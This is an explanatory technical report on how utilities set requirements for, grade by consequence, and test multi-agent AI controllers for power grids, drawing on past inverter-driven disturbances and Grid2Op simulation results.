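# Validating and overseeing multi-agent controllers in power grids

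## Multi-agent controllers and how a grid is operated

A multi-agent controller is a set of software agents that together control an electricity grid or part of one. Each agent monitors and adjusts its own part of the network, such as one battery site or a group of substations, and coordinates with the others by exchanging messages. In most grids today, measurements travel to a control room, where staff and central software decide what to do and send commands back out. Some utilities want to move some of these decisions closer to the equipment, mainly because small generators, batteries and controllable loads are multiplying on their networks. Any multi-agent controller has to fit in with the grid's several existing layers of automatic control and with the person in charge.

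### What the operator keeps within limits

The operator sits in the control room and is responsible for running the grid in real time. Much of the job is keeping frequency, voltage and line loading within limits.

Frequency is the number of cycles alternating current completes per second, which is 60 (60 hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe. It is nearly the same everywhere on an interconnected grid and reflects the balance between generation and demand. When demand exceeds generation, the spinning generators slow down and the frequency falls. When a large load drops off, they speed up and the frequency rises. Either can happen within seconds. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's transmission grids, issued an alert about computing facilities whose demand drops or oscillates within seconds. According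 to the American Public Power Association, such events leave little or no room for a real-time response. EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* explains that the problem is the reverse of a power station failing, because generation suddenly exceeds demand.

Voltage differs from place to place, so an operator has to watch it at many points. Engineers usually express it per unit, which is the measured voltage divided by the nominal voltage. A common normal range is 0.95 to 1.05 per unit. On a 12.47-kilovolt distribution circuit, 0.95 per unit is about 11.85 kilovolts. A short circuit can pull the voltage down in milliseconds, while a change in load or sunshine moves it over seconds or minutes.

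Line overloads cause damage more slowly still, over minutes, as excess current heats the line and makes it sag. *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this in a simulated grid developed with the French transmission company RTE, where a line disconnects automatically if it stays over its limit for more than three consecutive five-minute steps. Its power then shifts to neighbouring lines and may overload those too, which is how a local problem can become a blackout. Over hours, the concerns are different, such as a battery running empty before the evening peak or an inaccurate forecast of solar output.

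### The layers of control already in place

Utilities use several layers of control because people can't react to a short circuit within milliseconds, and the relays that can are unable to plan for the evening peak. The times below are typical and vary with the equipment.

| Layer | What it does | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Protection relays and reclosers | Detect a short circuit and cut off the affected section | Tens of milliseconds to a few seconds |
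| Local controllers | Hold one device or one site at its target voltage or power | Milliseconds to about a minute |
| SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) | Brings measurements to the control room and takes commands to equipment | Seconds |
| Energy management systems (transmission) and distribution management systems | Estimate the state of the whole network, look for coming trouble, calculate what each resource should do | Seconds to minutes |
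| Control-room staff | Interpret alarms, decide on switching, direct the crews in the field | Minutes to hours |

A recloser is a switch that opens on a fault and closes again automatically after a short wait, since many faults, such as a branch touching a line, clear on their own. Engineers calculate relay and recloser settings in advance from the currents they expect on a given network layout. An agent that operates switches can change that layout, and the protection settings may then no longer fit.

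The operator is at the top of the control stack. In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro reports that Vikas Singhvi of the Electric Power Research Institute divides the operator's work into making sense of alarms and forecasts, weighing options, and acting by switching or dispatching. Line crews do some of the switching by hand, on the operator's instructions.

A multi-agent controller usually belongs in the middle of this stack, where it can coordinate local controllers with one another. Without it, either the management system coordinates them or they run uncoordinated. A multi-agent controller is too slow to replace a relay, and the operator keeps overall responsibility.

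### Three microgrids and a low voltage

Distributed energy resources are small generators, batteries or controllable loads connected near customers. A microgrid is a local group of loads and these resources that can run connected to the main grid or alone. *Citadels Final Report* (Schneider, Nordy and colleagues, 2023) describes how US national laboratories and the Electric Power Board of Chattanooga, a utility in Tennessee, gave a group of microgrid controllers a way to raise a low voltage together.

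They do this with reactive power. In an alternating-current circuit, motors, transformers and the lines themselves store energy in magnetic fields and return it many times a second. Reactive power, which engineers measure in volt-amperes reactive (var), is the size of this back-and-forth flow. It delivers no net energy, but the current that carries it lowers the voltage along the lines. An inverter, the electronic converter between a battery or solar array and the grid, can supply reactive power nearby, so less of it has to travel through the lines and the local voltage rises.

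In an invented example, agents at three microgrids, A, B and C, publish voltages of 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96 per unit. Each agent receives the other readings and calculates the same average, 0.94. Because the average is below the threshold of 0.95 and two of the three agents measure a low voltage at their own site, the group treats the dip as a problem on the wider grid. If only A had measured a low voltage, a local fault or a bad sensor would have been more likely.

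The agents next calculate how far the voltage has fallen short:

$$G = \sum_k w_k \, \frac{V_{nom} - V_k}{V_{nom}}$$

Here $V_k$ is the voltage at microgrid $k$, $V_{nom}$ is the nominal voltage (1.0) and $w_k$ is the weight that the group gives to that reading. With equal weights of one third, $G$ is (0.08 + 0.06 + 0.04)/3, or 0.06. Each agent then asks its own inverter for an amount of reactive power

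$$Q_k = K_k \cdot G \cdot R_k$$

where $R_k$ is the reactive power the microgrid has to spare and $K_k$ is a gain that sets how strongly it responds. Suppose the gain is 5 everywhere and the three have 500, 300 and 100 kilovars to spare. They supply 150, 90 and 30 kilovars, which is 30% of the spare capacity in each case. C contributes even though its own voltage is fine. The agents measure again, adjust their gains according to how the voltage responded, and repeat until the shortfall is small enough or they reach a fixed number of rounds.

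This is a consensus algorithm, in which agents agree on a value or an action by exchanging messages, without a central controller. The weights need not be equal. Schneider and colleagues calculate each agent's weight by multiplying three factors: the accuracy of its sensors, a trust score between 0 and 1 that can depend on who owns the microgrid, and its electrical closeness to the main grid. If an agent's readings look improbable, its trust score falls and its voltage counts for less in the average.

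An agent is software that observes part of the grid, chooses actions towards a goal and can exchange messages with other agents. The systems now in use or under study differ a great deal in how their agents choose actions.

### Three kinds of agent

Rule-based and consensus agents follow a procedure that engineers wrote down, so a tester can calculate beforehand what they should do with given inputs. They are typically used for voltage support and for coordinating microgrids. In a 2022 field demonstration at Chattanooga, they adjusted the reactive power of a real battery in closed-loop operation, in which commands reach equipment without a person approving each one. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) repeats a common objection that distributed voltage control relies on precise network models and complete measurements, and that real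 distribution networks seldom have either. This objection applies more to methods that calculate the best setting for every device than to the averaging scheme above, which needs little beyond the measured voltages but does not optimize the settings.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning learn by trial and error instead of following a written procedure. They nearly always train in a simulator, where a numerical reward scores each action. Researchers have applied the method to voltage regulation, frequency control, demand response (getting customers to shift their consumption) and energy storage, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026). They have also studied how to change the layout of the transmission grid by switching, which can relieve an overloaded line at little cost. RTE started a competition on this problem in 2019 to help operators find options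 they might miss, according to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

Controlling a grid is difficult because there are so many possible actions. At a substation with two busbars (the conductors that lines, generators and loads attach to), seven attached elements allow $2^{6} - 1 = 63$ arrangements. On the largest grid that Marchesini and colleagues simulate, 11 agents share 118 substations, and one agent that controls only five substations has 65,706 possible actions. They found that current multi-agent methods struggle on these tasks. Many learned controllers also lack explicit safety mechanisms during training, as *Human-AI Teaming Framework* points out for voltage regulation.

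Even so, at least one trained agent has acted on a live network. In June 2026, in Xinchang County in eastern China, a dispatch agent built with reinforcement learning responded to a surge of solar power by ordering hydropower units to stop and changing the operating mode of five lines, according to Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026). This shows that a utility was willing to let a learned controller issue commands, but because only one agent was involved, it is not evidence of how several would behave together. The article does not describe what limits the agent worked under.

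Language-model agents are the newest kind of controller. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, describe them as working in a loop. The agent observes its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts by calling a tool or issuing a command, and updates its memory before starting again. In grid work the tools are mostly established engineering programs. *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies* (2026), for example, connects several agents to PSS®E, a standard simulation package from Siemens, which does the calculations. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, divide the work in the same way for a model of the Greek transmission network. The language model picks the analysis and fills in its inputs, conventional solvers produce the numbers, and the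 operator must first approve any action that would have an effect outside the analysis.

The California ISO, which runs most of the state's transmission grid, uses several language-model agents daily to review planned outages of power stations and lines. Each night, some go through more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes, flag anomalies and write a report. Others answer questions about procedures and monitor critical outages. Human reviewers make the final decisions. These figures come from Khuhro, an executive at the company that supplied the system, so they are best read as the supplier's description of the system, not an independent test of its performance.

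AI in control rooms usually advises human operators, whatever technique it uses. According to VDE (2026), GridCompanion, an assistant from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST, helps control-room staff with analysis without intervening in the grid. At the State Grid company in Jiaxing, China, a "virtual chief dispatcher" helped the human dispatcher on duty deal with a tripped line during a typhoon, according to China Daily (2025). ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine learning as a way to give recommendations to the people who run the Texas grid. All three are single tools, so they provide little evidence about coordination between agents.

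Some of the reasons utilities use AI only for advice are unrelated to how capable the software is. Chinese law does not yet settle who is responsible for an AI tool's mistakes. Gao Hongchao, a scientist on a national project on virtual power plants, told Dialogue Earth's *How far can AI improve China’s power grid?* that this is why grids there mostly use AI to assist decisions. An expert quoted in Wilden (2026), *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why.

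### Why distribute control, and what a central controller does better

The usual centralized way to manage a growing number of small energy resources is a distributed energy resource management system, a program that sends instructions to all of them from one place. Schneider and colleagues see three weaknesses in it. It can handle only a limited number of devices in practice, it is a single point of failure, and it copes badly with mixed ownership. The last may be the hardest to solve through engineering, because a factory or hospital with its own microgrid has its own priorities and may not want the utility to command its battery. In the Chattanooga design, the utility's management system communicates only with the microgrids that the utility owns. Privately owned microgrids can still join the consensus, disclose only what it requires and decide how far to take part.

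Speed is another argument for local control. In Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024), Yousu Chen, an engineer at the laboratory, describes a shift away from "one centralized brain" and says that local control makes instant local decisions feasible.

The case for distributed control still rests partly on expectation, since Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that Chattanooga has few microgrids so far and that conventional central software could coordinate them. The Chattanooga agents need no central decision-maker, but they still find one another through a shared message server. Unless the utility duplicates that server, its failure would stop all the agents from communicating.

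A central controller monitors the whole network, so it can look for the best overall solution and check a proposed action against every line's limit. An agent with only a local view cannot do this, and on a tightly coupled grid a sensible step in one area may overload a line in another. Al-Refai and colleagues also warn that when agents exchange messages, a small error by one can spread as others act on it. A central system is also simpler to supervise because the operator has one program to query or switch off, and an investigator has one log to read.

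In practice, designers mix the two. Marchesini and colleagues let local agents manage batteries and cut back renewable output in their own areas, but have one agent adjust the other generators for the whole grid, because generation and demand have to balance across all of it. At Chattanooga, the microgrid controllers coordinate reactive power among themselves, and the utility's distribution management system supervises them.

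## Setting the requirements a controller must meet

A wrong command on a power grid can black out thousands of customers in seconds or kill a line worker. The conditions most likely to expose a flaw in a controller, such as a heatwave or two failures at once, are also rare, so a few good weeks on a live network are weak evidence that the controller is safe. Utilities therefore want long validation. Jones, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Cognito Framework Workbook*, a guide for utilities from Idaho National Laboratory, treat "extensive validation" as mandatory before a fully autonomous system operates. Marot, Bessa and colleagues, in *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, warn that with less human oversight, people may gradually lose some of their understanding of how the AI's decisions affect the grid.

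Testers also need to know what counts as a failure, so a requirement should be as specific as "after any single line trips, the voltage at every substation returns to between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit within 60 seconds", rather than "the controller must keep the voltage safe", which can't be tested. A usable requirement has a quantity to measure, a limit, a test that reproduces the danger, and a fallback, which is the predefined safe behaviour when an agent, sensor or communication link fails.

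### Disturbances involving simpler automatic controls

The best evidence on what to require comes from conventional equipment, mostly solar inverters and protection relays that follow fixed settings. None of the cases below involved AI agents, but they are relevant because many separate devices, each working as configured, together endangered the grid.

Until 2011, German rules required generators on the low-voltage network to disconnect when the frequency reached 50.2 hertz, according to FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011). The rule was reasonable for a single rooftop, because an unusual frequency can mean that part of the network has separated from the main grid, and a generator that keeps that part live endangers people. But when many units share one threshold, they can put the whole interconnected system at risk, according to *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security*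 (2014) by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators. On a sunny day, a modest surplus of generation could have pushed the frequency to 50.2 hertz, switching off much of Germany's solar power at once and leaving a large shortage. *Grid-related ancillary services*, from the German economics ministry (BMWi), describes a resulting drop in frequency that grid operators could no longer offset. Even allowing for Germany's later retrofits, the potential loss was more than 8,000 megawatts (MW), while planners design the continental grid to withstand a sudden loss of 3,000 MW.

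Engineers found this problem through studies rather than a blackout. Correcting it still meant retrofitting about 400,000 solar plants, NS Energy reported. Bernd Engel of the Technical University of Braunschweig told pv Europe that since 2012, German solar inverters have reduced their output gradually as the frequency rises instead of switching off. An inverter that disconnected at exactly 50.2 hertz would have passed any test of the inverter alone. In *The German 50.2 Hz problem*, the testing company DNV recommends testing the system as well as its components.

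NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) describes a loss of solar generation in California during the Blue Cut Fire. On 16 August 2016, the fire caused 15 short circuits on high-voltage lines, and relays cleared all of them normally. The worst lasted about 2.5 cycles, or 42 milliseconds. Solar plants responded to it by cutting their output by 1,178 MW, although the fault itself had disconnected none of them.

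About 700 MW of the lost output came from inverters that calculated the frequency almost instantaneously from a waveform distorted by the fault. They calculated 57 hertz or less and tripped within 10 milliseconds, although the western grid's frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz. Roughly 450 MW more came from inverters that stop feeding in current while the voltage is outside their normal range, some of which were slow to resume. An ambiguous requirement was part of the cause, because many manufacturers had read NERC's own standard as requiring inverters to trip instantly at 57 hertz. NERC recommended considering a clarification that inverters may trip at that frequency if the equipment needs protecting, but are not required to.

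A similar event occurred in Texas five years later, on 9 May 2021, when a surge arrester failed at a power station near Odessa. A breaker cleared the fault within three cycles. NERC and Texas RE's *Odessa Disturbance* (2021) puts the total loss of generation at 1,340 MW: 192 MW at the power station, 36 MW of wind and 1,112 MW of solar, some of it up to 200 miles away. The solar plants tripped or reduced output for several reasons, including overvoltage protection and inverters losing synchronization with the grid's waveform. NERC and Texas RE trace these problems to missing or unclear performance requirements. Owners had to document that their settings complied with the standard, and auditors checked the documents, but plants kept tripping at voltages they should have ridden through. Several owners could not identify what equipment their settings protected.

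The losses have continued since. WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* lists four in 2024, all after faults that relays had cleared properly. In the largest, in March, 28 units lost a total of 1,046 MW.

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 was far worse, and it began with high voltage. Many Spanish renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, meaning their reactive power stayed in proportion to their active power. They were absorbing reactive power, which holds the voltage down. When large plants cut their output by about 500 MW shortly after 12:32, they absorbed less, and the voltage rose. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the grid then lost 355 MW around Granada at 12:32:57, 727 MW around Badajoz 19 seconds later, and another 928 MW across five provinces almost immediately afterwards. Each loss removed more absorption and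 pushed the voltage higher, so more plants disconnected. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* puts the total at more than 2,500 MW in about 78 seconds. More than 50 million people lost power.

The investigators found no single root cause. Some plants had overvoltage protection set below the required level, and some tripped with no time delay, so a brief voltage spike was enough to disconnect them. Automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers when the frequency falls, worked as designed, but its designers had planned for a shortage of generation, not a cascade driven by high voltage.

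The same blackout also supports the case for more automation. Staff had to manually switch Spain's shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and staff had no time to connect the rest. According to Power Magazine, the panel recommends controlling the reactors automatically and checking that generators' protection settings match what the system needs.

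### The N-1 criterion

Grid planners already use a standard safeguard against sudden losses, the N-1 criterion. It requires the grid to keep operating after the loss of any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator, with every remaining element within its limits.

Suppose two identical lines supply a town and each can carry 100 MW. If demand is 120 MW, each line carries 60 MW, which is within its limit. If one trips, the other has to carry all 120 MW and overloads. The N-1 limit for the pair is therefore 100 MW. An agent that checks only present loading would accept a switching action that creates this situation, so the requirement has to apply to the grid as it would be after the next failure.

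N-1 also governs reserves. NERC explains that each part of the North American grid keeps enough spare generation to cover its most severe single contingency. A widespread loss of solar power during a single line fault may exceed that amount. The criterion works only if the list of single events is right. Spain's grid had passed the operators' N-1 calculations that morning, according to Digital Substation, but those calculations did not protect it against dozens of plants reacting to the same high voltage.

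For a multi-agent controller, the list of elements should include each agent, each communication link, any shared message server (like the one at Chattanooga), and each program that several agents run. Ten agents running the same software version have the same bugs, and a bad update can disable all ten at once. Counting that as one failure is stricter than counting it as ten separate, unlikely ones, but the solar losses support doing so.

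### How several agents can fail together

An agent can pass every test on its own and still cause trouble in a group. Six dangers need requirements of their own.

Agents can issue conflicting commands. For example, one agent might adjust a transformer's ratio to hold a circuit's voltage at 1.00 per unit, while another controls a battery inverter on the same circuit and aims for 1.02 to leave a margin for the evening peak. Each keeps undoing the other's correction, which wears out the transformer's mechanical contacts and uses up reactive power capacity that the inverter may need later. Fixing one problem can also worsen another. Half an hour before the Iberian blackout, Spanish and French operators calmed an oscillation by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this also raised the voltage.

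The German problem was that many devices could react the same way at once. A fleet of agents can recreate it even if the rules set no common threshold. If 2,000 home batteries of 5 kW each switch from charging to discharging on the same price signal, the grid almost instantly gains 20 MW. Agents can also act in unison because they learned from the same training data or restart together after an outage.

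**Oscillation.** Agents can overcorrect as a group even when each one is cautious. Let $x_t$ be the voltage error in round $t$, and let each of $N$ agents correct a fraction $k$ of it without allowing for the others. The error in the next round is

$$x_{t+1} = (1 - Nk)\,x_t$$

and it shrinks only if $Nk$ is between 0 and 2. With three agents and $k = 0.5$, an error of 0.04 per unit becomes −0.02, then 0.01, and dies away. With five agents the same error becomes −0.06, then 0.09, and keeps growing. No agent has changed; the utility has merely connected two more sites. Approval for three agents is thus no approval for five. Real controllers oscillate too: investigators traced one of the swings before the Iberian blackout, at 0.63 hertz, to unstable power converters in a part of southern Spain.

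Agents that act on old data can correct the same problem twice. For example, an agent at microgrid A measures a low voltage and corrects it, then the agent at B, still relying on the earlier message, corrects it again. The delay the group can tolerate depends on how strongly the agents respond, and engineers calculate this limit when they test the communication network. A frozen sensor is harder to detect than a delayed message because it may attach a new timestamp to an old value.

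A **faulty or hostile agent** that sends false data is called Byzantine in the technical literature. If the three microgrids from the earlier example now have true voltages of 0.98, 0.94 and 0.97, the average is 0.963, above the threshold of 0.95, so the group should do nothing. But if C sends 0.80 instead, the average falls to 0.907 and two of the three sites appear low. The shortfall $G$ is then 0.093, and with a gain of 5 the agents commit 47% of their spare capacity, or 420 kilovars, to a dip that doesn't exist on the wider grid. If this lifts B above 0.95, the two-out-of-three rule prevents another round, so one such agent does limited harm here, though two could keep the group responding.

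A standard result in distributed computing is that a group of agents exchanging unsigned messages needs at least $3f + 1$ members to guarantee agreement when $f of them may send false or inconsistent data. A group of microgrids therefore needs at least four members to tolerate one such agent. The agents could still agree on a wrong voltage, so they also need plausibility checks on each reading.

A controller must not operate a device on which a crew is working, and this requirement has to cover every action that could energize the line, not just commands to the switch that isolates it. Before a crew starts, the operator isolates the line and places a safety tag in SCADA to show that nobody may operate the switch. The agent responsible for that switch could obey the tag while an agent at a microgrid further along detects a dead line, starts its battery to restore supply, and energizes the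 line from the other end. Crews ground lines to guard against this, but the controller's designers should not rely on it.

### From dangers to requirements

The limits should come from what the grid can tolerate. Suppose that on the circuit shared by the three microgrids, each extra 200 kilovars raises the voltage by 0.01 per unit, and the utility accepts a sudden rise of at most 0.02 per unit. The agents together may add at most 400 kilovars at once. Their full spare capacity is 900 kilovars, so they could exceed this limit, and the 420 kilovars caused by C's false reading would do so.

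The table applies the same method to each danger. The numbers are illustrative values for this invented circuit, and another utility would have to work out its own.

| Danger | Measured quantity | Limit | Test | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting commands | Opposing commands on one circuit within five minutes | None | Give two agents incompatible voltage targets | Hold present settings, alert the operator |
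| Many devices reacting alike | Reactive power added within one second | 400 kilovars | Send every agent the same dip; restart all agents together | Staggered start and a cap on the rate of change |
| Oscillation | Size of each voltage swing compared with the one before | At most half | Switch a large load with the maximum number of agents connected | Stop coordinating; each inverter follows fixed local settings |
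| Old data | Age of the data behind each command | 10 seconds | Delay, drop and freeze messages | Ignore the group, use local measurements only |
| Faulty or hostile agent | Voltage change that one false agent can cause | 0.01 per unit | Make one agent send extreme, then plausible, then inconsistent values | Exclude the agent from the average |
| Crew at work | Commands that could operate a tagged device or energize its line | None | Attempt every such command, including with tag data missing | Block the command; treat unknown status as tagged |
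| Loss of any one element | Line loading and voltage after the loss | Line ratings; 0.95 to 1.05 per unit | Remove each line, generator, agent, link and shared program in turn | Return to the last settings that passed N-1 |

All the tests measure behaviour, because Odessa showed that documents prove little. Testers also need to run them in combination, because a crew may be at work on the day the message server fails. A fallback that is safe for one agent may not be safe when twenty agents adopt it together. If every inverter stops coordinating and switches to its local setting in the same second, the fallback itself creates the problem of many devices reacting alike.

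Switching off is seldom a good fallback. The Blue Cut and Odessa plants protected themselves by stopping their supply of power just when the grid needed it. Jones and colleagues suggest that a system whose outputs go out of bounds might revert to conservative, rule-based operation instead of halting.

### Grading by consequence

Different agents need different amounts of testing. Jones and colleagues sort AI uses in utilities into four levels according to what happens if the system fails. Monitoring small energy resources ranks low because ordinary alarms still work and staff have time to check. Forecasting demand ranks moderate. Dispatching distributed energy resources ranks high because errors can spread across several circuits. Autonomous real-time control of protection, stability and grid layout ranks highest because a mistake takes effect before anyone can review it.

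They classify autonomous control as a future technology without significant operational use. This is already somewhat dated, because the dispatch agent in Xinchang has changed the operating mode of lines on a live network, though more slowly than protection relays act.

The grade depends on an agent's authority as well as its task. Errors by a voltage agent have less serious consequences when it only recommends settings to a person than when the same software applies them itself in closed loop. It would make sense for a utility to grade each stage of a project separately and require more evidence before each increase in authority.

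The workbook also has a scoring sheet, on which a team gives the possible failure 0 to 5 points in each of nine categories, including loss of service, safety, equipment damage and cost. A total of up to 15 is low risk, 16 to 30 medium and 31 to 45 high. The total can hide a severe risk in a single category. Suppose an agent's one serious failure is energizing a line under repair, which could kill someone. That failure might score 5 for safety and 1 in each of the other eight categories, for a total of 13, which is low risk. The four-level grade may catch such a case, but a simpler precaution is to let the worst single category set the minimum risk level.

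Jones and colleagues ask teams to consider three ways an AI system can fail: it is unavailable, it is wrong, or it is too slow. This list suits a single system, so for a multi-agent controller the team has to add the failures that arise between agents and score them for the whole group. One battery that responds incorrectly may be a nuisance, but 2,000 doing so together can exceed what the local grid can absorb.

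### Counting trials without a failure

A higher grade calls for a lower failure rate, and low rates take a surprising number of trials to demonstrate. Let $p$ be the chance that the controller fails in any one activation. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

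$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

Suppose a field pilot has two activations a day for 90 days and no failures. After these 180 trials, the bound on the failure rate is 3/180, or about 1.7%. At two activations a day, the result is still consistent with up to about 12 failures a year. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or just over four years at the same pace. With one failure in n trials, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so one failure in 180 trials gives 2.6%, and the 1-in-1,000 target then requires about 4,700 trials.

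All of this assumes independent trials, and a grid pilot rarely has them. Two activations on the same mild afternoon test nearly the same thing. Statisticians handle this with an effective number of trials,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of trials in each cluster of similar conditions and $\rho$ is the correlation between them, from 0 for independent trials to 1 for exact repeats. If the two activations on a given day have a correlation of 0.5, the 180 trials are worth 120 and the bound rises to 2.5%. If the weather comes in week-long spells, each cluster has 14 activations. With the same correlation the pilot is worth only 24 trials, and the bound is about 12%.

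The team can't estimate $\rho$ for failures from the pilot either, because the pilot recorded no failures. They have to assume a value and justify it. They also can't multiply the number of trials by the number of agents, because three agents running the same program on the same circuit during the same dip are much closer to one trial than to three. A pilot from March to May also provides no evidence about a July heatwave, whatever the value of $\rho$.

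Simulation can supply thousands of varied trials quickly, but the resulting bound on the failure rate applies to the real grid only as far as the simulator is accurate. Thousands of trials are also too few for the most serious failures. Showing a failure rate below one in a million would take about 3 million trials, or some 4,100 years at two a day, and no number of trials can demonstrate the zero failure rate that a line crew needs. The utility has to prevent those failures by design, with a block outside the agents that stops the dangerous command whatever they decide, and then test the block.

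## Testing the agents in grid simulation

A utility first tests its agents against the requirements in simulation, because a simulated blackout harms nobody. The team chooses a grid model, builds scenarios, picks simpler controllers for comparison, runs cases that were not in the agents' training, injects faults and interprets the results. Much of the published evidence on trained agents comes from Grid2Op, an open-source simulator that the French transmission company RTE developed.

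### One step in Grid2Op

Grid2Op models grid operation as a sequence of steps, usually five minutes long. At each step the agent receives an observation that includes the output of every generator, the demand at every load, the grid's current layout and the loading of every line as a fraction of its limit. The agent can then switch a line on or off, move equipment from one busbar to another, change a generator's output, cut back a wind or solar farm, use a battery, or do nothing. It can also test an action on a short forecast before taking it. By default, it may reconfigure only one substation per step.

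Next, the simulator reads new demand and generation from a prepared time series. A power-flow solver uses the physics of the network to calculate the voltages and the flow on every line. The simulator then applies the overload rules. With the default settings in Grid2Op's *Parameters*, a line trips if it stays over its limit for more than two consecutive steps, or immediately if the flow passes a higher threshold, such as twice the limit. It then stays out of service for ten steps. If a line with a limit of 500 amperes carries 540, the agent has about ten minutes to relieve it before it trips.

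The agent finally receives a reward and the next observation, unless the episode is over. An episode ends early if the grid can no longer supply a load, if part of it becomes isolated, or if the solver finds no workable state. Disconnecting every line would remove all overloads, but under these rules it ends the episode at the first step, as Grid2Op (2020) explains in a tutorial. The usual score is survival, the number of steps before a blackout. A full episode on the most common test grid has 8,064 steps, or 28 days.

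### Choosing the grid model

That test grid has 14 buses, the connection points in a grid model, which here correspond to 14 substations. They are joined by 20 lines. Larger versions have 36 and 118 substations. The small grid is useful for finding programming errors and comparing designs with little computation, but results on it are weak evidence about a real transmission network, which may have thousands of buses.

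The team also has to decide how much physics to include. The quickest option is the "direct current" approximation, which leaves out reactive power and voltage differences. A full alternating-current calculation is slower but more accurate. Both describe a steady state, and *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) calls this whole line of research steady-state. A steady-state solver jumps from one settled condition to the next, so it cannot show the 42-millisecond short circuit of the Blue Cut Fire or the 0.63-hertz swing before the Iberian blackout. Agents that act within seconds need to be tested in a dynamic simulation, which follows the grid through fractions of a second and takes much longer to run.

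Grid2Op also takes the generators' voltage targets from its time series or a separate module, so it suits agents that relieve congestion (overloaded lines) better than agents that control voltage. A good congestion score is not evidence that an agent controls voltage well. To test voltage agents like those at Chattanooga, a team would need a model of the distribution circuit and its inverters, with time steps short enough to show the agents' exchanges. The team would measure the size of each voltage swing and how long the voltage takes to settle, and compare the results with those of inverters on fixed local settings.

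### Scenarios and baselines

A scenario combines a time series of demand and generation with a list of outages. The 14-bus grid comes with 1,004 scenarios, which testers should divide into three groups: one for training, one for choosing the best version of the agents, and one for the final test. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (de Mol, Viebahn and colleagues, 2025) put 70%, 10% and 20% of the scenarios in these groups. A team that uses the final group repeatedly starts choosing designs that happen to suit it, which in effect turns the group into training data.

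Random scenarios rarely contain the worst combinations, so the team has to write those by hand. It should also remove uneventful days or count them separately, since any controller passes them.

The simplest baseline is a controller that does nothing, and its score depends heavily on the scenarios. Fabrizio, Losapio and colleagues (2025), in *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, found that it survived an average of 998 steps in one set of ten scenarios and 647 in another. De Mol and colleagues measured 1,528 steps for this baseline on the same 14-bus grid, but they built automatic line reconnection into every controller. Scores from different papers are therefore not comparable.

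A stronger baseline is a greedy search, which simulates every available action one step ahead and picks the one that keeps the highest line loading as low as possible. It involves no learning, but in de Mol and colleagues' test without outages it survived 7,717 steps, compared with 6,744 for a single trained agent. Tests should also compare a multi-agent controller with a good central controller, since the utility could install that instead. Grid2Op can run conventional optimization and rule-based programs as well as trained agents, so testers can run all of them on the same scenarios.

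### The competitions

The best-known tests are the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, which ran from 2019 to 2023. The first used the 14-bus grid and allowed only switching. The 2020 rounds tested robustness, the 2021 round also required agents to warn operators of trouble, and the 2022 round used a grid of 118 substations. A rule-based expert system came second in 2021, and most successful entries combined a trained agent with engineers' rules and simulation of the proposed action.

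Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, retraced this development by running a series of controllers on the 14-bus grid:

| Controller | Share of the 28 days survived |
|---|---|
| Early learning method (DQN) | 1.1% |
| Do nothing | 10.5% |
| Standard learning method (PPO), changing generator output | 20.7% |
| PPO, switching | 40.3% |
| PPO, switching, taught in stages from an expert's examples | 51.2% |
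| PPO with tuned rewards and engineers' rules | 91.8% |
| Tree search guided by learning (AlphaZero type) | 92.8% |
| The same, rewarded only for survival | 98.4% |

The AlphaZero type of agent searches several moves ahead, as a chess program does. It needed about 40 million training steps, compared with about 100,000 for the best PPO version. Of the last four scores, those for the best PPO version and both tree searches are the peaks that each run reached during training. These peaks somewhat overstate the performance a utility could expect, because it has to commit to one version of the software before it sees the final result.

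Simple rules account for much of this performance. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) worked with grid operators to design *RL2Grid*, a set of standard tests. They added a rule that the agent does nothing while every line is below 95% of its limit. On the 14-bus grid, this raised DQN's survival from 7% to 86% and PPO's from 74% to 99%. On the grids with 36 and 118 substations, however, no method they tried with switching actions survived more than 29% of a month. They limited training to 48 hours, so longer training might improve these results, but the near-perfect scores on the 14-bus grid don't automatically carry over to larger grids.

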